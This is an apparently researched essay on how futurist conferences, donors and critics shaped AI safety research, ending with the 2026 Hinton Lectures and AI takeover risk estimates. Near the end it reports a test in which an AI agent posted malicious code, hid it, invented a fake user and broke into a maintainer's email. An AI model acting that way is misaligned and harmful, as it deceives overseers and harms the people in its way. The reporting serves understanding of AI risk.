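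Members of the AI safety field trace its tradition to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and present "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, as the step that turned philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. Only two of that paper's 170 references are by Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The origins a reader would infer from a reference list can therefore differ greatly from those the field's members describe.

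Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped the same two literatures, using papers collected up to 9 July 2025. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so for safety they extended their earlier set of 383 papers with 1,397 more from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI and Bostrom's institute. They grouped the papers by the words in their titles and abstracts, then classified risks and remedies by hand.

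The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and harms that had already happened, while the safety papers focused on risks from future AI abilities. Both covered transparency, reproducible research and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because these usually lack useful publication data. Their study, like Roytburg and Miller's, shows little about how much talks and online essays from the 2000s influenced current papers.

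The debate about extinction is much smaller in refereed journals. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases for peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI, found 188 separate items and judged 81 relevant. They complained of bold claims with little support and of machines described as if they were people. They also repeated an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The scarcity of journal articles suggests that research on controlling machines won more academic acceptance than predictions that machines might kill everyone.

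AAAI has meanwhile become one of the main hosts of safety work. Roytburg and Miller included its annual conference among the 12 they searched, and their own paper appears in the AAAI-hosted proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The change had begun by 2015, when an AAAI workshop accepted a paper on machines that let people correct them or shut them down. Yudkowsky was one of its four authors, though he had not been on the society's panel six years earlier.

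### Why a citation may be missing

The simplest explanation for a missing citation is that the older work didn't help with the later research. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They needed statistics and econometrics to work on a speech recogniser that fails on unfamiliar accents, and nothing said at a Summit would have helped. Kurzweil's forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone test a cleaning robot either.

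Newer work also replaces older work in every field. A researcher who needs a definition of power-seeking will cite Turner's theorem rather than a talk about a chess robot. When Ngo and colleagues discussed dates for human-level AI, they cited surveys of published researchers and an estimate based on computing costs. Sometimes even the same paper changes category. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" is a MIRI technical report in the 2015 list and a preprint on a public server in the 2016 one. A count by place of publication makes it look as if the argument had moved from futurism to computer science, although it had not.

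Some authors may also have wanted to keep their distance. Amodei and colleagues put Bostrom's institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They wrote that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, and it probably made the paper more acceptable to engineers who disliked talk of superintelligence. Yet they cited nine works from the two organisations in the same passage, and their references named both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom authors afraid of guilt by association would have left out.

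*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and Krueger, is a long technical agenda that is openly about human extinction. It recommends Good's 1965 paper, Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's 2012 paper as further reading. This compromise credits the early authors without making the technical proposals depend on their work.

The timing of the first two lists helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Russell and colleagues published their priorities in late 2015, and Amodei and colleagues followed in June 2016. That left little time for new research to replace Omohundro's argument, although the papers on shutdown that Amodei and colleagues cited did date from 2016. His reputation is also unlikely to have changed much. The two papers differed most in purpose, since Russell and colleagues surveyed long-term questions and Amodei and colleagues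 proposed experiments. This difference is the most likely reason Omohundro appears in the first list but not the second.

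## Did the conferences help or hurt alignment research?

Reference lists don't record donations, jobs or reputations, so a conference could have affected alignment research without being cited often. Supporters of the Singularity Summit credit it with bringing the field rich donors and some of its researchers. A less favorable view is that it put professors off, because speakers who warned about AI shared a stage with speakers who promised immortality. Both views may give the Summit too much weight, since many AI researchers began to take the danger seriously only after the Singularity Institute had sold the Summit.

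### Donors and recruits

Some links between the Summit and later safety work were recorded at the time, while others come from people who described them years later, when they knew how things had turned out.

| Person or company | On record from the time | Told afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Began matching gifts to the Institute in December 2005 and joined its advisers in February 2006 | – |
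| DeepMind | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year DeepMind began | Hassabis caught Thiel's attention at a party during the visit |
| Jaan Tallinn | Matched gifts to the Institute, with Edwin Evans, in December 2010 and January 2011 | He had found the subject by reading Yudkowsky online |
| Katja Grace | – | She went to the 2009 Summit after reading about AI risk online |

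Timelines dates Thiel's first matching offer, worth up to $100,000, to before the first Summit in May 2006, so the Summit did not win him over. The Foresight Institute deserves more of the credit, because Christine Peterson had invited him to the dinner with Yudkowsky. Helping to found the Summit and speaking there may have kept him interested, and he or his foundation went on giving until 2015.

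The DeepMind story is the best known and the hardest to check. By Hassabis's later account, he and Legg needed an investor willing to back a company with no product that aimed to build general intelligence, and they knew that Thiel supported the Summit. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about chess, which Thiel played, instead of pitching the company, and Thiel asked to hear more. We can confirm from the programme only that the two founders had a reason to be in San Francisco, but Thiel did invest, and so did Tallinn. Hassabis had gone looking for Thiel, so he might have reached him some other way.

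Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes DeepMind as one of the places where, in the early 2010s, people could work on alignment with more money, time and prestige than a university offered. But DeepMind was also trying to build general AI. If Hassabis's story is right, a meeting co-founded by an institute that feared such machines helped fund one of the first serious attempts to build them. That was good for alignment research as a profession but may have been bad for safety, and nobody has a way to measure one effect against the other.

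Tallinn's money mattered at least as much as Thiel's, because he later helped found the Cambridge centre and fund the Puerto Rico meeting. He had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. Several of the Institute's larger donors first encountered its ideas in a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky began publishing online in February 2010. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings, including the Harry Potter story, with their decision to join the field.

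Grace's account in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* supports this. She recalls trying to contact Yudkowsky in 2008 because she wanted a clearer case for his plan. The next year she stayed for a few months with people who shared his worry, about twenty of whom were in the area, and was still not very convinced. She found that year's Summit "very lively", but she had already read the arguments and met the people. She properly joined the Institute's successor in 2014. By then hundreds of people had attended each Summit, and few of them took up the problem.

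Grace wrote the post to answer people who think the heads of AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products. The conference talks of 2006 and 2007 are useful evidence against that view because they took place before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic existed.

The largest later funder came to the field by another route. In May and June 2011 Holden Karnofsky discussed the Institute's work at length with Tallinn. Dario Amodei, who was later first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and head of Anthropic, joined their first call. Karnofsky had seen the Summit himself and still advised against giving to the Institute. Yet the grant-maker that grew out of his work, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also funds. That is more than 800 times what Thiel gave the Institute in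 the year to February 2011.

### The cost in reputation

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, believes he was the second person to enter AI research largely because he feared human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he describes joining Montreal's deep-learning group as a master's student in 2013. He wondered whether the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing people, or had never considered the question. Most had never considered it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said, "I think it will eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

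Krueger's story is good evidence that the belief sounded mad in one of the world's leading laboratories, but weak evidence that the Summit was to blame. His labmates seemed surprised that anyone had a view, and he doesn't report that any of them mentioned Kurzweil or the Singularity Institute. His supervisor Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, explained the public's fears by saying that "people read too much science fiction". For decades, films and novels had given people reason to associate such fears with science fiction.

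Kurzweil's predictions embarrassed professors, but they also drew Krueger, who later became a professor, to AI. Krueger thought AI belonged to fiction until he started college in 2007 and met a fan of Kurzweil's, who convinced him that its creation would be the most important event in human history. He then went looking for courses on AI.

Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were as suspicious of the alignment community as of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Reporters at the Summits had also made the comparison with religion. But Saphra was talking about recruiting, which the community did mostly through forums, training programmes and personal contact, and she didn't say where the suspicion began.

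The clearest sign of harm is that researchers told the Institute they might feel awkward working there under its old name. That was a real problem for an organization hoping to hire mathematicians. Still, the complaint was about the Institute's name, and the subject could recover without it. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, published in December 2009 while the Summits were at their height, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit, so at least one speaker still thought the idea respectable enough for students.

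AI researchers also had their own reasons to avoid grand claims. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), the resulting thesis, reports their worry that hype would harm their research by making people expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many admitted that they exaggerated a little themselves to win funding. The field had lost its backers in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, after researchers made promises they couldn't keep. Researchers who remembered those "AI winters" had a motive to avoid talk of superintelligence even without Kurzweil's conferences.

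Leading AI researchers signed an open letter on safety less than nine years after the first Summit, and Yudkowsky signed it with them. This is not what the comparison with nanotechnology would predict. Chemists kept Drexler out of the field he had made famous, which is the strongest argument that early publicity does lasting damage. But the chemists also had federal money to protect, and in 2009 there was no large public fund for AI safety.

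The timing also casts doubt on the idea that the Summit caused most of the stigma. If it had, mockery should have eased after the Institute sold the Summit in December 2012. Krueger remembers the opposite. Colleagues called him a fear-monger after 2014, in reaction to an Oxford philosopher's dry book. This isn't conclusive, because a bad reputation can outlast its cause, but it suggests that many researchers objected to the claim itself.

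### Hawking, Musk and a philosophy book

On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* printed a warning by Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. According to a University of Nottingham blog, the film *Transcendence* inspired it. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and in October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

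In December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" because of Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book. It responded first with expert opinion, citing a survey of the world's most-cited AI scientists. The wording matches Müller and Bostrom's poll, which also questioned many more people at conferences. Leaving out the conference attendees made the evidence stronger, and most readers would not have known that the poll included them.

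In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied AI risk warnings from 2014 to 2018. He called the commentators "expanding experts" because they were distinguished in other fields but their knowledge of AI was questionable. He followed their statements through the press and into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

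The study supports the view that the Summit mattered little to policy, since officials were responding to people far more famous than its organisers. But it starts in 2014, so it can't show whether earlier meetings made that response more likely. A mention of Hawking in a document also doesn't show what the document would have contained without him. At least one expert was also involved, since Russell had signed the warning in May.

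According to Krueger, virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they took to be ignorant speculation from famous people, and engaged with it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio went on Canadian radio to play down the danger and sent the recording to his research group, along with an article criticising the open letter from Puerto Rico. Krueger objected, and the email thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 of them Bengio's. Bengio later became one of the best-known advocates of taking the risk seriously. If Krueger is right, irritating specialists in public started a discussion that being polite to them had not, the opposite of the lesson Muehlhauser drew from nanotechnology. However, Krueger was a participant with strong views, and he describes one laboratory.

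Krueger recalls that Russell's advocacy drew less attention than the book, but as a professor Russell could bring the problem to doctoral students, which Hawking and Musk could not. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was one of those students in about 2014. In a recording from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where he now leads an alignment group, he recalls that Russell presented it as an interesting problem, and that he took it because everyone else already had a thesis topic. He does not attribute any of this to a futurist conference. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues cited his work on machines that accept being switched off.

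Deep learning owed even less to the conferences, and it changed minds directly. Krueger had expected human-level AI to be about a century away. Late in 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had just won the main contest in image recognition, and in one afternoon he cut his estimate to a couple of decades. This fits Selman's explanation of why his colleagues changed their minds. It also suggests that both futurists and engineers influenced Krueger, since he got the question from a follower of Kurzweil and Hinton's course made it urgent.

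The other causes are harder to separate from the conferences. Bostrom and Tegmark had both spoken at Summits, but Bostrom had published his paperclip example in a philosophy paper in 2003, three years before the first Summit. He would probably have written *Superintelligence* without the Summits, but perhaps not without the transhumanist meetings and mailing lists of the 1990s, where he had developed his ideas.

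### The movement's roots and its closed habits

The conferences could also have done harm by succeeding. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make this argument most fully in a paper presented on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, that their values descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and that they are the reason companies are trying to build general AI.

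The conference programmes support much of the family tree, since More, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky appeared at the same events for years. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarising Jaiswal (2025), names Thiel and Tallinn among the influential figures. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists the Singularity Summit under singularitarianism.

On this view, the people who promised paradise and those who warned of extinction helped each other. Both groups told investors that general AI was the most important thing in the world, and Thiel and Tallinn funded both the warnings and the development. People treated unfairly by existing software had no such patrons. Gebru and Torres also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system for safety when its builders do not agree on what it is supposed to do.

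Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The label groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster. The Summits had the same problem on a smaller scale, since Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shared a stage but disagreed about the main point. A claim's origins also can't show that it is false. The strength of Omohundro's argument about a chess robot, for example, doesn't depend on who his friends were.

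Gebru and Torres can reply that they are explaining where the money and attention went. Their argument is stronger on that question, and the DeepMind investments are a good example. The descent from eugenics they describe is less useful for judging whether a superhuman machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous.

In a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed asked how speculation about general AI turned from "a niche thought experiment" into something policymakers treat as inevitable. She and her colleagues had studied the community's current online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities both recruit members and produce knowledge, and that each activity supports the others.

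The worry is that weak claims can survive without anyone acting in bad faith, because the people best placed to criticise them have little reason to join the community. A student might read a forum, take its career advice and find a job at an organisation whose donors read the same forum. She then writes papers and forecasts that persuade the next student.

There is some evidence that alignment research has been insulated from outside scrutiny. Transformer reports that even professional alignment researchers can't join the Alignment Forum until existing members come to trust their posts. In 2023 Krueger listed reasons that researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at ordinary machine-learning conferences, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment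 papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded this pilot sample alone. It included no ordinary AI papers for comparison, so it can't show that alignment research is worse than neighbouring fields.

In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) answers the charge of insularity by pointing out that the people involved come from many countries and include lawyers, philosophers and engineers with something to lose from regulation. This shows that the concern has spread, but not that these people check one another's work, and Frazier counts some who have never described themselves as members of the community. A better defence is that peer review is slow compared with progress in AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research,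 told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world", and conferences take at least about three months to review a paper.

Ahmed and her colleagues did not study any futurist conferences. The Summits were more open to sceptics than what followed them. Brooks, Norvig and Horgan contradicted the organisers' favourite ideas in front of a paying audience and the press, while a sceptic today might need an invitation or the trust of forum members.

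### If the conferences had not happened

The Summits brought AI risk more public attention for a few years. They gave reporters an event to cover, and *Time* set its 2011 article at one of them. Without the Summits, Kurzweil's books would still have sold, but newspaper readers would have been less likely to come across Yudkowsky's warning. From 2014, Hawking and Musk reached so many more people that the earlier coverage can hardly have mattered.

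Without the conferences, university hiring would probably look much the same. In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, Russell and Norvig had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded. Norbert Wiener, another respectable source, had published a warning in 1960, long before the Summit, in an essay that Wang discusses. Progress in AI later gave Russell a reason to think the question urgent.

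Safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, Saphra told Transformer, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Universities are now limited mainly by money. A doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. No change in the subject's reputation would have closed that pay gap or reduced the number of chips needed.

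The conferences had a mixed effect on publication. Omohundro's paper would have existed anyway, but without the Summit's invitation to Chalmers, philosophers might have waited years for a careful version of Good's argument. The subject still drew criticism after it reached print. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Huw Price, who had hoped in 2012 to make the subject academically respectable, wrote a reply. He explained that he chose *Nature* as his target partly because it had "a bigger pulpit in science policy" than other critics (Price 2023).

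The conferences could have affected alignment research most through funding, but that effect is also the least certain. Thiel was already giving before the first Summit, but the largest effect anyone can plausibly claim for the Summit depends on a conversation Hassabis and Legg had with him at a party. If they had not met him, DeepMind might have started later, or smaller, or with investors who cared nothing about safety. Any of these would have changed both the danger and the resources for studying it.

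### The Hinton Lectures of 2026

On the evenings of 9 to 11 November 2026, Paul Christiano spoke in a Toronto theatre about losing control of AI. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, hosted the talks. Since the Singularity Institute's workshop in 2012, Christiano had developed a method at OpenAI for training AI from people's ratings, been technical director of the US government's AI Safety Institute and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

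*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that an OpenAI board member's first and "most important" sentence was that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that machines pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the coming year and his view that laboratories should stop work on better algorithms "right now". If the 10% and coin-flip figures rest on the same assumptions, the second and third years each carry a risk of about 25%, so he expects the danger to grow quickly.

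In 2026, Christiano also told a theatre audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Tallinn had said much the same about himself, but privately, to Price in the taxi.

The evidence had also changed. Omohundro had used an imaginary chess robot as his example, while Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Shivaune Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'* for *Forbes Australia*. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When human maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done, invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into a maintainer's email. One test can't establish how likely a takeover is, but this one recorded a machine treating people as obstacles. Hinton told the audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed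 machines more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

| | Singularity Summit, 2006 | Hinton Lectures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main names | Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others | Hinton and Christiano |
| Backers | Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, the Singularity Institute and others | The insurer Manulife, the telecoms company TELUS, the Global Risk Institute and the AI Safety Foundation |
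| Share on danger | One talk title in eleven | All three lectures |
| Government action | No speaker known to favour regulating AI | The subject of the third lecture |
| Access | Free, open to the public and press | Ticketed, with recordings online |

The third evening of the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) covered scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation, which Hibbard had looked for but not found among the speakers of 2006. The programme has no talk on ageing, brains or the copyright wars. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano expected government action to be hard partly because a machine could set people against one another, so that an ordinary person could not tell whether the trouble came from AI or from officials and companies abusing it.

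Some of the old circle remained, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, who sat on the committee that nominates the lecturers. Headlines also still exaggerated what speakers said. Wells's subtitle has a top researcher saying that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had called it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and had put the odds of a takeover at about even if nobody slowed down.
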